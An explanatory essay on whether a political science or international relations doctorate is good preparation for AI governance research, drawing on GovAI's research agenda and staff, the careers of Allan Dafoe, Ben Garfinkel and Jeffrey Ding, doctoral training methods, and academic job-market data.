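# Is a political science or international relations doctorate the best training for AI governance research?

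## What AI governance researchers do and what employers ask for

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers ask what a safety law should require of AI developers, which tests a company should run before it releases a model, how AI affects employment, and whether rival governments could agree on limits and check that the other side keeps to them. Technical AI safety is a separate field, whose researchers try to engineer systems that behave as intended. The two fields partly overlap, since anyone drafting a rule about testing has to know what the tests can detect.

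Several people who shaped AI governance research, including Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Jeffrey Ding, studied for doctorates in political science or international relations. Their choice gives newcomers some reason to consider the same training, but how much depends first on what the work now involves and what employers look for.

### Where researchers work and what they produce

University researchers write journal articles and books and supervise students. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for instance, has co-directors, postdoctoral researchers and affiliated doctoral students. One of the co-directors, Robert Trager, has published two books and many articles in journals such as *International Organization*.

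Think tanks direct their research at officials and legislators. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington as its main example. CSET's staff began work on AI export controls, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were following these issues. A few years later, CSET staff were testifying to Congress about hardware controls.

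Research nonprofits do similar work with more freedom over format. The largest share of the evidence below comes from one of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training organisation that began at Oxford and is now independent. Its researchers write policy memos, blog posts and academic papers, and advise governments and companies directly. Epoch AI, another nonprofit, measures and forecasts trends in AI development.

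Governments employ researchers too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models for national security risks and develops standards. In early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised a post in *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* (agentic AI systems carry out tasks on their own). Governance researchers at AI companies can influence how their employers handle risk, though 80,000 Hours warns that working at a leading developer may also help advance AI capabilities.

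People move between these settings, sometimes without changing jobs. Markus Anderljung of GovAI helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair, and earlier worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office. So a researcher's most important reader may be a civil servant who has a deadline and will never see the journal version.

### How the questions have changed

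Dafoe was running GovAI, a group of almost a dozen people at Oxford, when he described the early field in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018). He divided the research into three parts. The "technical landscape" covered trends in AI, the strategic properties of advanced systems and the difficulty of making them safe. "AI politics" covered how companies, governments and publics behave as each pursues its own interests. Dafoe reserved the name "AI governance" for the third part, which asked what institutions the parties should build, and on what values, if they could cooperate.

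Much of this concerned international politics. Dafoe and his colleagues read up on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, the American proposals of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. He explained that the parallel was imperfect because nuclear energy was useful but not crucial, whereas AI could bring gains in every sector, so the incentive to develop it would be far stronger. Inspectors could also identify the steps in the nuclear cycle that only a weapons programme needs, but a capable AI agent built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. He argued that a mistaken belief can be enough to cause an arms race. A government that thinks another regards AI as decisive must worry about the risks the other will take, whatever its own view of the technology.

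A scholar of war and diplomacy would recognise all of these problems. But Dafoe also named mass unemployment, inequality, monopoly and surveillance among the dangers of AI as it already existed in 2018, and these are as much subjects for economists and lawyers as for political scientists.

The balance had shifted by the time of GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which groups the year's research into six workstreams:

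- **Risk management** concerns the practices of AI companies. Researchers worked out how outsiders could check whether a company keeps to its own safety commitments, and criticised policies that let a developer relax its precautions because a competitor has released a similar model.
- **Threat modelling** estimates how AI could contribute to serious harm, for example through biological or chemical weapons.
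- **US policy** included a comparison of the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. The totals came out about the same, which suggests that American companies are building in the Emirates for some reason other than cost.
- **Economics of AI** included a randomised controlled trial of AI tools in legal work, with productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks.
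- **Regulatory design** included a forecast of how many models will cross various thresholds of training compute, the computing power used to build a model, through 2028. Legislators use such thresholds to decide which developers a law covers.
- **Agent governance** deals with AI systems that act for their users. One proposal was for shared protocols that would tie an agent to an accountable person.

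One of the threat-modelling projects illustrates the daily work. Luca Righetti studied what the biological tests that companies run on their AI models imply about the real risk of an attack. He built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In this model, if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty.

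That project requires some biology, some probability and a good deal of care with experts' guesses, but little international relations theory. The trial of legal tools and the data-centre comparison are applied economics, and the work on compliance is closest to law and auditing.

The change came because researchers now have products and statutes to study. Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director, recalls in the report that the most impressive AI systems of ten years earlier were "more or less toys". Researchers in 2018 had to reason about future systems and institutions, and the history of nuclear diplomacy was one of the few sources they could draw on. GovAI's risk management team, by contrast, planned to spend much of 2026 on how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

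International politics still has a place in the field. GovAI lists the geopolitics of AI among its topics, and its plans for 2026 included research on how states use AI, including for military purposes. In 2025 it also published a review of public attitudes to AI, a subject that suits political scientists, using a database of more than 200 surveys and studies. GovAI's portfolio is also an imperfect measure of the field, since other organisations have different priorities. The Oxford initiative that Trager helps to direct, for example, has a stronger interest in international agreements. Political science seems to have gone from supplying much of the early agenda to being one useful discipline among several.

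### What employers and advisers ask for

GovAI's main research post is the Research Fellow, which has a two-year renewable contract. In November 2026, GovAI said it welcomes people from "a wide range of academic and professional backgrounds" for the job and wants "a demonstrated ability to produce impactful research" on AI governance and a commitment to the mission. The job description doesn't mention a degree, and neither does the one for Research Scholars, who come for a year to develop their careers. In July 2026, GovAI advertised pay of £75,000 to £103,500 for Research Scholars.

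The fellow's job is not a junior one, even though it has no degree requirement. A longer advertisement that GovAI circulated in July lists the duties as setting a research agenda and bringing other people onto it, briefing policymakers, producing original work, convening events and helping to assess new hires. Fellows also supervise junior researchers. A doctorate prepares people for part of this, chiefly producing original work and setting an independent agenda, but prepares them less well for briefing policymakers and convening events.

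The advisers at 80,000 Hours largely agree. Their guide, as of June 2026, says that the work does not require one specific background and calls prior research experience "the single most important qualification". They count full-time jobs, university coursework, internships and independent projects as experience. They say that time in government or a think tank also helps, as does deep knowledge of AI or of a related subject such as administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity. They write that a master's or a PhD can be useful, and that some research roles require one, but that either takes a lot of time. They add that many policy fellowships, the paid placements through which people enter policy work, require an advanced degree.

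This advice is compatible with doing a doctorate, since doctoral students gain research experience. A person with three good papers on AI regulation meets GovAI's criterion whether or not they earned a degree for them. But the advice removes one argument for enrolling, that the title itself helps a candidate get hired. The choice then depends on how quickly and how well each route leads to research that others use.

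"Impactful" is also a hard standard to apply. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may prove useless, and the advisers concede that even after a policy passes, it is hard to know whether a given study mattered. People who hire on past impact must therefore rely partly on substitutes such as publications, references and reputation. Credentials can influence hiring through these substitutes, even when the advertisement doesn't mention them.

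80,000 Hours and GovAI are not fully independent sources, because Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is the main supporter of the first and a donor to the second. Employers outside this funding network may value formal qualifications more. Universities do, since a permanent academic post in political science normally requires a doctorate.

### Who GovAI has hired

An employer's staff list is a rough check on what it claims to want in job advertisements. On 26 November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed eleven research staff at the level of Research Fellow or above. The count below covers those eleven and excludes the executive director, research managers, and scholars and visitors on temporary terms. It counts each person once, by the highest degree listed in their GovAI biography or, where that was missing or incomplete, in a profile from another institution.

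| Highest degree | People | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 6 | Economics, experimental psychology, law, machine learning, political philosophy, and one probably in political science |
| Master's | 3 | Development economics, philosophy, global public policy |
| Bachelor's | 1 | Experimental psychology |
| None given | 1 | – |

Trager probably has a doctorate in political science. He is a professor of the subject at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his profiles call him a doctor without naming the field. A looser count could include John Halstead, the director of research, because many politics departments teach political philosophy. That makes one or two political science doctorates out of eleven people, just over half of whom have a doctorate in some field.

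For some of the eleven, training and work match closely. Jonas Freund, who leads the risk management team, has a doctorate in law. Bharat Chandar has a doctorate in economics from Stanford and has studied how workers adjust when AI changes hiring. Alan Chan works on the governance of AI agents and did his PhD at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The Bennett School at Cambridge lists his PhD subject as machine learning. Sam Manning, who measures AI's economic effects, has a master's in development economics and previously did research at OpenAI.

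Others came to the field from more distant backgrounds. Noemi Dreksler has a doctorate in experimental psychology and ran GovAI's surveys before moving into risk management. Matthew van der Merwe, who models the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, has a master's in philosophy and once analysed cement company shares. Sophie Williams has a bachelor's degree and has advised UK ministers. Zaheed Kara has a master's in policy and came from the Canadian government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

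The temporary researchers have equally varied backgrounds. Among ten of the sixteen scholars and visitors on the same page, Karthik Tadepalli has a doctorate in economics, Bhuvana Sudarshan has one in bioengineering, and Michela Barbieri worked in the UK Parliament while completing a doctorate in pure mathematics. Pablo Villalobos has two bachelor's degrees and a research record from Epoch AI. Zachary Bernstein has 20 years of experience in US national security, and Alex Leonidou practised law for 15 years before joining the British government's AI policy team.

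Political scientists are more common among the people who founded, direct or oversee GovAI. Garfinkel studied for a doctorate in international relations, and Ding, a board member, teaches political science. This fits the change in the research agenda, but with so few people it could be chance. A staff list also cannot show whether a doctorate made anyone more likely to be hired, because it omits rejected applicants.

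### The degrees, and a better question

A doctorate is a research degree that ends in a thesis, an original work that specialists examine. Most universities call the degree a PhD, and Oxford calls it a DPhil. American students usually take a year or two of courses first, while British students start the thesis almost immediately. International relations is a subfield of political science in the United States and often a separate degree in Britain.

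A law degree is professional training in reading, applying and arguing about legal rules. In the United States it is usually the JD, which takes three years after a first degree. Many other countries teach law to undergraduates. Edward Foley, a GovAI scholar, for example, has an undergraduate law degree (LLB) from Auckland and a master's in public policy from Cambridge. Someone who wants to do legal research can go on to a doctorate in law, as Freund did.

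A policy master's degree lasts one or two years and consists mostly of courses in public policy, security studies or international affairs. Its students are usually preparing for jobs in government or think tanks, and some have already had a career. Jake Steckler, who studies AI and national security at GovAI, had been a US Army aviation officer and took a master's in public administration at Harvard.

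Whether a political science doctorate is the best training for a staff like this one depends on the research, the person and the alternative. Explaining why states keep or break agreements takes different skills from checking a developer's safety commitments. A 22-year-old graduate with no publications has more to gain from years of supervised research than an official with two decades of experience and a list of contacts. The alternative may be a law degree, a year at GovAI or a job in government, each of which would also leave a record of work to show the next employer.

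## How the doctorate figured in the careers of Dafoe, Garfinkel and Ding

Dafoe, Garfinkel and Ding started doctorates in politics at different points in their careers. Dafoe finished his before he worked on AI. Garfinkel started his after he had a job in AI governance, and Ding worked in the field during his. The order matters because a doctorate can't have contributed to work someone did before starting it.

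### Allan Dafoe

Dafoe was interested in AI well before his doctorate. He told Wiblin and Harris that as an undergraduate he saw a chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that extended the growth of computing power far into the future. He thought the chart was crude and Kurzweil's predictions about society were too optimistic, but he concluded from it that very powerful computers would arrive within a century. He looked for a degree that would let him study this and enrolled in a doctoral programme in science and technology studies at Cornell.

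The programme suited Dafoe badly. Scholars there explained technologies through the choices of the people who made and used them, usually in detailed studies of single cases, whereas he wanted to explain patterns that last for centuries. His master's thesis was on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change regardless of what people want. One of his cases was Japan, whose rulers tried to isolate the country until an American fleet arrived to demand trade. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limits how far a society can refuse a new technology. In a second interview with 80,000 Hours, in February 2025, he recalled that his department regarded determinism as a straw man. He eventually published the argument as a journal article in 2015.

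Dafoe moved to political science at the University of California, Berkeley, planning to study how AI would affect jobs, but then became absorbed in war and peace between great powers. Berkeley awarded him a PhD in political science in 2012. Some web pages wrongly attribute the degree to Yale, where he taught afterwards. The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) in San Diego, which gave him a dissertation fellowship for 2010–11, writes on its profile page, IGCC's *Allan Dafoe*, that the dissertation was on terrorism deterrence. That may have been an earlier plan. The finished dissertation, Dafoe's *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012), is about whether leaders go to war to protect their reputations.

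Dafoe defines resolve as the probability that a leader will escalate a particular dispute to war. A reputation for resolve is what others infer about this from past behaviour. The effect of caring about such a reputation is hard to measure, because a leader who is known to care about it may face fewer challenges, so a simple count of wars could mislead. Dafoe built mathematical models of a crisis to work out what one should observe once this is taken into account, and derived four predictions. He then tested them in two ways:

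- With Devin Caughey, he compared American conflicts under presidents from the South, where a "culture of honor" puts more weight on a person's reputation, with conflicts under other presidents.
- He compared leaders early in their time in office, when they have the most to gain from establishing a reputation, with the same leaders later on.

Both sets of results fitted the predictions, and Dafoe concluded that concern for reputation seems to be a very important cause of war. The comparison of leaders with themselves is probably the stronger evidence, since Southern presidents may differ from others in ways unrelated to honour.

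Although none of this was about AI, much of it carried over to Dafoe's later work on the subject. His warning that a mistaken belief can start an arms race relies on the same kind of reasoning, in which each side acts on what it thinks the other thinks. The publication list on his website shows other links. He and the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran survey experiments on how threats provoke people and surveyed American attitudes to AI. He and Waqar Zaidi wrote a history of the Baruch Plan for controlling nuclear technology.

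The degree also led to a job at Yale, where Dafoe taught the final statistics course for doctoral students in political science, according to the Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*. But the academic career gave him a reason to put off working on AI, which he had told himself he would start once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines couldn't beat people at the board game Go. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo did so in 2016, Dafoe decided he couldn't wait and contacted Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The following year, Dafoe was still an assistant professor at Yale but was helping to build the Oxford group that became GovAI.

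Dafoe left for DeepMind in 2021. He had been informally advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he would have more influence inside the company, where he could see the decisions they faced. His team has tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing extreme risks. In November 2026, GovAI's staff page listed him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at what is now Google DeepMind.

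### Ben Garfinkel

Garfinkel took degrees in physics and in mathematics and philosophy at Yale, and thought about going into the philosophy of physics. But he had begun to doubt that the field was useful or would lead to a job, according to *Fireside Chat*, a public conversation between him and his colleague Anderljung. (The transcript mistakenly puts his first degree at Oxford.) He had also become interested in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how they can do the most good. Dafoe happened to be looking for researchers, and Garfinkel became a research assistant for about a year while also working at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He then went into AI governance full-time.

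Anderljung remarked that this sounded a bit random. Garfinkel agreed that there was "an element of randomness", but said it wasn't a random thing to do, because he was already aware of AI governance. He also recalled that almost no one was working on the long-term questions around 2016. An employer could hardly have required a record in the field then. Garfinkel said much of the early research was probably naive, since the people doing it had only just arrived and knew little about AI.

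Garfinkel had built such a record before he began a doctorate. When Monrad and Stehlík interviewed him for *An Interview with Ben Garfinkel, Governance of AI Program Researcher*, about a year after the Oxford programme started, he was a research fellow, had consulted for OpenAI and had co-written a report on the malicious use of AI. He was also studying whether military uses of AI would favour attackers or defenders.

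He and Dafoe published a paper in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019 on a closely related question, how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides put in more resources. In their model of a ground invasion, small armies favour the attacker, because the defender has too few troops to cover the whole front and the attacker can go through a gap. As both armies grow, the gaps close. Similarly, in their model of cyberattacks, extra effort first helps attackers find flaws in software, but once both sides are searching very thoroughly, the defender finds and repairs nearly all of them. AI could favour either side, depending on how much effort both are making to begin with. The subject is a standard one in international relations, but the method, a simple mathematical model in which one quantity grows, would be familiar to anyone with a physics degree.

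Garfinkel began a DPhil in international relations at Oxford roughly three years after he entered the field. He told Anderljung that his highest qualification was still an undergraduate degree in an unrelated subject, and that it seemed useful to have "a proper degree" in something closer to governance. He already had a job in the field, so he cannot have needed the DPhil to enter it. He may have wanted it for later jobs, or for readers outside the small group who knew his work.

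It is unclear whether Garfinkel received his doctorate. According to GovAI's biography, he "earned" his Yale degrees before "studying for" the DPhil, and his thesis was on how economic growth promotes international security. GovAI doesn't state that the DPhil was awarded. In any case, he became GovAI's executive director, and Dafoe has said that the organisation has done even better under him.

The years of study may well have helped in other ways. In 2024 Garfinkel, Dafoe and Morgan MacInnes published an article in *International Studies Quarterly* on how competition and technology shape the internal structure of states, a topic close to what people study in an international relations doctorate. But it is just as close to Dafoe's old interest in technological determinism, so it is hard to say how much the degree contributed to the article.

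### Jeffrey Ding

Ding came to Oxford with a more relevant education than either of the others. He had studied Chinese, economics and political science at the University of Iowa, and won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for postgraduate study at Oxford. He completed an MPhil, a two-year master's degree, in 2018 and a doctorate in 2021. During his studies he worked as a researcher for GovAI and CSET, a Washington think tank. He held fellowships at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation from 2020 to 2022, and then became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University.

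Ding's doctorate is the most closely connected of the three to his later work on AI. He studied how technological revolutions allow one great power to overtake another, and developed his answer in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Many scholars had argued that the country whose companies dominate the newest and fastest-growing industries, known as leading sectors, collects the profits and pulls ahead.

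Ding argues that this misses how general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing work. They can improve production in almost every industry, so the country whose ordinary businesses adopt them most widely gains the most. Adoption takes decades because factories have to reorganise and need many competent engineers to adapt the technology to their own work. A country that trains such engineers in large numbers can therefore beat a rival that has better scientists or more famous inventions.

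He tests this by comparing three periods:

- In the first industrial revolution, Britain had a strong cotton industry, but Ding attributes its rise mainly to the spread of machinery through many trades. Britain had plenty of skilled mechanics, while France was at least its equal in advanced science.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry. The United States nevertheless became the leading economy, as machine tools and the use of interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing.
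- In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and American businesses adopted computers more widely.

The Japanese case is the most useful because the leading-sector view predicted a change that never happened. Ding also did a statistical analysis of technology adoption across countries, according to *Jeffrey Ding, Ph.D*, a speaker's biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. But three cases are few, and other explanations are possible. For example, the United States had a much larger population than its rivals, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the 1990s. AI may also break the pattern. If AI systems can do much of the engineering that adoption requires, a shortage of engineers might slow a country less than it did in the past.

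If Ding's theory is right, a government that counts breakthroughs at its top laboratories will misjudge who is ahead, and should look instead at how many hospitals, factories and offices use AI well. Ding testified about his research before the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023. Schmidt Sciences named him an Early Career Fellow that year for his work on AI and competition between states, and in 2025 his book won the Lepgold prize, which Georgetown University gives for books on international relations.

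But Ding was well known in AI policy before he finished the doctorate, largely because he could read Chinese. As a graduate student he started ChinAI, a weekly newsletter in which he translates Chinese writing about AI. *Jeffrey Ding*, his staff profile at George Washington University's Elliott School, gives the readership as more than 12,000. Many Americans were talking about a race with China, and he could show them what people in China were writing. He had learned Chinese before Oxford, and starting the newsletter didn't require a doctorate.

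Reading Chinese sources every week probably gave Ding material on how China was adopting AI, and the theory gave him a reason to care about adoption. A translator without the theory might have become a respected China specialist, but would have been less likely to write that book.

### Three careers as evidence

The case for the doctorate is strongest for Ding, because his main contribution grew out of it. The case is fairly good for Dafoe, who applied his training to a new subject, and weak for Garfinkel, at least as an explanation of how he got started. A prospective student might still conclude that this kind of programme is a good choice because three of the best-known people in the field took it.

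All three were picked because they had succeeded, so their careers are weak evidence of whether a doctorate improves the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people start a doctorate in politics hoping to work on AI and 10 become prominent, while 20 people go straight into a job and 10 become prominent. Both routes produce the same number of prominent people, but the success rate is 10% for the doctoral students and 50% for the others. To judge the doctorate properly, we would need to know about the students who dropped out, changed subject or never found an academic job, who are rarely profiled.

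Even a complete list of students wouldn't show whether the doctorate is the best training, because universities choose whom to admit. The Rhodes committee had picked Ding, and Dafoe had hired Garfinkel, before either man studied at Oxford. People this able might have done well by several routes, and the degree can look more effective than it is because able people take it.

Dafoe, Garfinkel and Ding also entered the field early. Wiblin's impression in 2018 was that very few people anywhere had been thinking about the subject two years before. A newcomer could take on a large, untouched question and had few competitors for a post. In the 2025 interview, Wiblin observed that people who joined the field early had done very well in their careers. Dafoe agreed, though he thought it was still early for anyone who wanted to join. Some early entrants had quite different training. Anderljung, for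 instance, came to GovAI from management consulting and from running a charity in Sweden.

The value of entering the field early makes a doctorate look worse in one respect, because someone who had spent those years on an unrelated thesis would have missed the chance. Ding avoided this by studying a subject relevant to AI while working for GovAI. Dafoe entered the field in time because he abandoned his plan to wait for tenure first.

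These three cases are also not independent. Dafoe hired Garfinkel and wrote papers with him. He also wrote two with Ding, one on what makes a resource "strategic" and one on how general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armed forces. Dafoe is a scholar of international relations, so it is not surprising that his group produced research in that field or that its members found it worth studying further. If he had been an economist, a similar list of early successes might include more economists.

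Garfinkel's work with Dafoe also suggests that people can learn to do this research by working with someone experienced. Garfinkel published in a security studies journal with Dafoe, an experienced political scientist, before he had any degree in the subject himself. He got some of what a doctoral student hopes to get from a supervisor, and GovAI paid him for the work. That arrangement depended on Dafoe, who had learned to do research in a doctoral programme and at Yale. A research group may need somebody with that training without every new member needing it.

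In his dissertation, Dafoe compared leaders with their later selves because so much else differs between one leader and another. Garfinkel can be compared with his earlier self in roughly the same way, since he did AI governance research both before and after he began his DPhil. He was a published researcher before he began it, and afterwards he rose to run GovAI. By then, however, he also had several more years of experience, the field had grown, and Dafoe, GovAI's founding director, had left for DeepMind. Any of these could account for the promotion. Ding's book is easier to trace to a doctorate because it rests on a comparison of three industrial revolutions. That comparison took years of reading, which few employers would have paid him to do.

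## What the doctorate teaches and what it costs

Universities sometimes pay for years of reading like Ding's because they expect the student to eventually produce original research without much help. How useful this training is for AI governance depends on what students learn and what else they could have done in that time.

### How the training works

American students read the main work in two or three branches of political science, take courses in statistics and often game theory, and then sit exams. British departments usually expect students to have learned the basics in a master's degree, such as Ding's MPhil.

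The training in methods is probably the most useful part of the doctorate for someone who wants to study AI. Formal theory, for example, uses mathematical models of people or governments that pursue their own goals. Suppose two governments have agreed to limit the training of large AI models, and one is considering cheating. It gains *g* if it gets away with it, loses *c* if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc* on average, so the government does better to comply when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *c*). With a gain of 2 and a loss of 6, inspectors need to catch more than one cheat in four. If AI becomes more valuable and the gain rises to 6, they need to catch more than one in two. The model doesn't establish how large the gain really is, but it shows that an inspection system that deters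 cheating today could stop doing so as the gain grows, even if inspectors catch cheats as often as before.

Causal inference is a set of methods for estimating the effect of one thing on another, usually by finding a fair comparison. A student might ask whether a safety law makes AI developers publish more of their test results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers under the law went from four reports a year to nine, while other developers went from three to six. Reports rose by five in the first group and by three in the second, so the estimated effect of the law is two more reports a year. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, which is doubtful if it applies only to the largest companies. There are also few large developers, so one unusual company could change the result.

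Process tracing means following a cause through the events of a single case. Suppose a government weakened an AI bill after companies lobbied against it. To find out whether the lobbying mattered, a student would collect drafts and meeting records, conduct interviews, and work out what evidence to expect under each explanation. Lobbying probably wasn't the reason if officials made the change before they heard from any company, but it probably was if the new clause copies a company's letter word for word. The method suits AI policy, where there may be only one or two cases to study, but officials may refuse to release documents and interviewees may misremember.

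After their classes, students must choose a research question, which can be harder than answering it. It must be important, still open, and small enough for one person to answer with existing evidence. American students defend a written proposal to a committee of professors. British students usually propose a topic when they apply, and the department reviews their progress after about a year.

Students then spend several years doing research and responding to criticism. A supervisor reads drafts, and people at workshops suggest other explanations for the results. The thesis is either a book-length study or a set of related papers, and specialists question the student about it at the end. Many students also submit papers to journals, where anonymous reviewers may reject them or ask for new analysis. This process can easily take a year. Students learn to anticipate objections this way, but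 the AI system they wrote about may be obsolete before the paper comes out.

A political science or international relations doctorate can suit AI governance research well. Benjamin Harack, a doctoral student in international relations, studies how AI could trigger a world war and how to prevent it. According to his University of Oxford profile, his strongest methods are formal theory, quantitative analysis and process tracing. In 2025 he was the first author of a report on how to verify international agreements on AI. But he also draws on his knowledge of computer chips and cryptography, and before he turned to social science he had specialised in semiconductor physics and spent a decade at Silicon Valley start-ups.

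### What students have to learn elsewhere

A politics student without Harack's background has to learn the technical side separately. The standard courses don't cover how developers train and test a model, why a test might miss a dangerous ability, or how to draft a legal clause that a company's lawyers can't get around. Students write thesis chapters that can take forty pages to reach a conclusion, so they get little practice in writing the one-page briefs that a minister's adviser may want within days.

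In 2018, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought AI was worth studying. But the subject didn't suit the methods some of them preferred, he said, because the future is hard to measure or run experiments on. He thought researchers should choose the question first and then the method, rather than choose questions because they are easy to study.

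Dafoe advised students to present AI as a case of something political scientists already studied, such as industrial policy or technologies with both civilian and military uses. He had found professors at Oxford and Yale who would supervise students if they framed the topic this way well. He also said that even people from less useful backgrounds "could retool within a year" and contribute. That is surprisingly short if a doctorate is supposed to be the best preparation, although newcomers had less to learn then because less was known.

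Both problems are smaller now. The standard methods work better for studying today's laws and AI products than for studying the future, and some departments are hiring people who study AI. The Ohio State University advertised for an *Assistant Professor in AI & Politics*, a post starting in August 2026 whose subjects included the regulation of AI. The University of Georgia advertised two tenure-track posts in national security and AI. In September 2026, Indiana University advertised for a scholar of international relations who studies new computing technologies and conflict (*Open Rank Professor of Political Science*, 2026). Four posts are a small job market, but a student is probably more likely than in 2018 to find a supervisor who already knows the subject.

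### Time, money and academic jobs

In the United States, 674 people received doctorates in political science and government in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table *Social sciences research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The median time from starting the programme to finishing was 6.0 years, and the median age at completion was 32.7. These figures exclude students who dropped out, so a new student's prospects are worse than they suggest.

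In the United States, the length of the degree is a bigger obstacle than money. Universities waived tuition for 93% of the 2024 group, and programmes commonly pay a stipend as well, often in return for teaching. The larger loss is what the student could have earned and learned in a job. GovAI's Research Scholars earn at least £75,000 a year, far more than a typical stipend.

British doctorates usually take three to four years. Scholarships last about as long, but they are competitive, and students without one must pay their own fees and living costs. For someone with only a first degree, a master's adds a year or two, so the British route takes four to six years, which is not always much shorter than the American one.

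The academic job market in the United States is poor. The American Political Science Association's survey *Students on the Job Market* (2026) found that 77% of candidates got a position in 2024–25, down from 87% the year before. Of those who got one, about 38% had a tenure-track job, the kind that can become permanent. Half took other academic jobs, and 13% left academia. Roughly three in ten candidates therefore got a tenure-track job. The survey covered only 181 students, and its separate figures for candidates with and without a finished thesis imply an overall placement rate nearer 85%. Even at that rate, about a third of candidates would have got a tenure-track job.

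Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. APSA's jobs board listed 262 posts from January to June 2026, down from 328 in the same months of 2024 (APSA, 2026). About 33 of the 262 were in international relations, and only 93 were tenure-track, though universities advertise more tenure-track posts later in the year. The Midwest Political Science Association's board listed 1,188 full-time academic posts in the year to June 2025, up 9.4%, but the tenure-track share fell (MPSA, 2025).

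A candidate's university also makes a large difference to their chances of a tenure-track job. Jepson and Hatemi, in *Where You Earn Your PhD Matters*, looked at every tenure-track political scientist in the 122 American departments that award doctorates. The top fifth of departments had trained 75% of them, and the bottom half less than 5%. Forty-nine programmes had placed no graduates in such jobs in ten years. Some of this must be because the top departments admit stronger students. Still, a department's recent placement record is worth checking for anyone who sees a professorship as a safe fallback. Most British universities have no American-style tenure track, and new graduates there often start on fixed-term contracts.

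It has also become harder to get in. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that 55 large American research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral applicants in all subjects for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025. They blame uncertainty over federal research funding. Several politics programmes stopped admitting students altogether for a time:

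- Boston University took no applications in political science for 2025–26, as WBUR's *Boston University suspends humanities PhD programs* (2024) reported.
- George Washington University, where Ding teaches, paused its programme for autumn 2026, according to UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026).
- The New School in New York is pausing admissions for 2026–27 while it reviews the degree, as its programme page, The New School's *Politics (PhD)*, explains.
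- Northeastern University will admit political science students only every other year and will skip the autumn 2027 cycle, according to The Huntington News' *CSSH will not accept doctoral students for three departments this year*.

Yale plans to have 13% fewer doctoral students in the humanities and social sciences by 2028, a change that Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment* calls probably permanent. Harvard is partly reversing its cuts. After falling by about half, its doctoral places will return to 80% of their usual number in this admissions cycle, though individual departments may get more or less (Gerstein, 2026, *FAS to Restore Ph.D. Admissions to 80 Percent of Historical Levels*).

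### The case for and against

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes a strong case for the degree. The post mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a technical safety research nonprofit. He is interested in how people become "research leads", who come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and decide what to do when the results come in.

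Gleave argues that people learn to judge research ideas mostly from mentors. Testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student with a good supervisor can therefore get feedback on ideas every week instead of twice a year, and can learn the reasons for it. Gleave adds that students get three to five years of funding, enough time to try two or more risky projects, and have considerable freedom, whereas a junior employee usually works on somebody else's ideas. Gleave doesn't recommend a doctorate for most jobs in AI safety, and he concedes that it does little to teach people whether a project matters outside academia.

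*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. It argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world, partly because academics are too far from AI companies to know which problems are urgent. It also says that many students are unhappy and that feedback is slow, since a project can take a year and a student may see the supervisor once a week at best. The degree takes three to seven years, and the writer thinks people who mainly want skills or credibility should consider going straight into a job.

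Gleave and the forum writer disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that the quality of the mentor matters enormously, that mental health is a serious problem among doctoral students and that academic incentives have little to do with practical impact. They differ mainly over what a student would do instead of a doctorate. Gleave often compares it with working alone or carrying out a manager's plan, while the forum writer compares it with working on a good team at a company or nonprofit. The forum writer grants that such jobs are hard to get and that a doctorate can be the best choice for people who have tried for them and failed.

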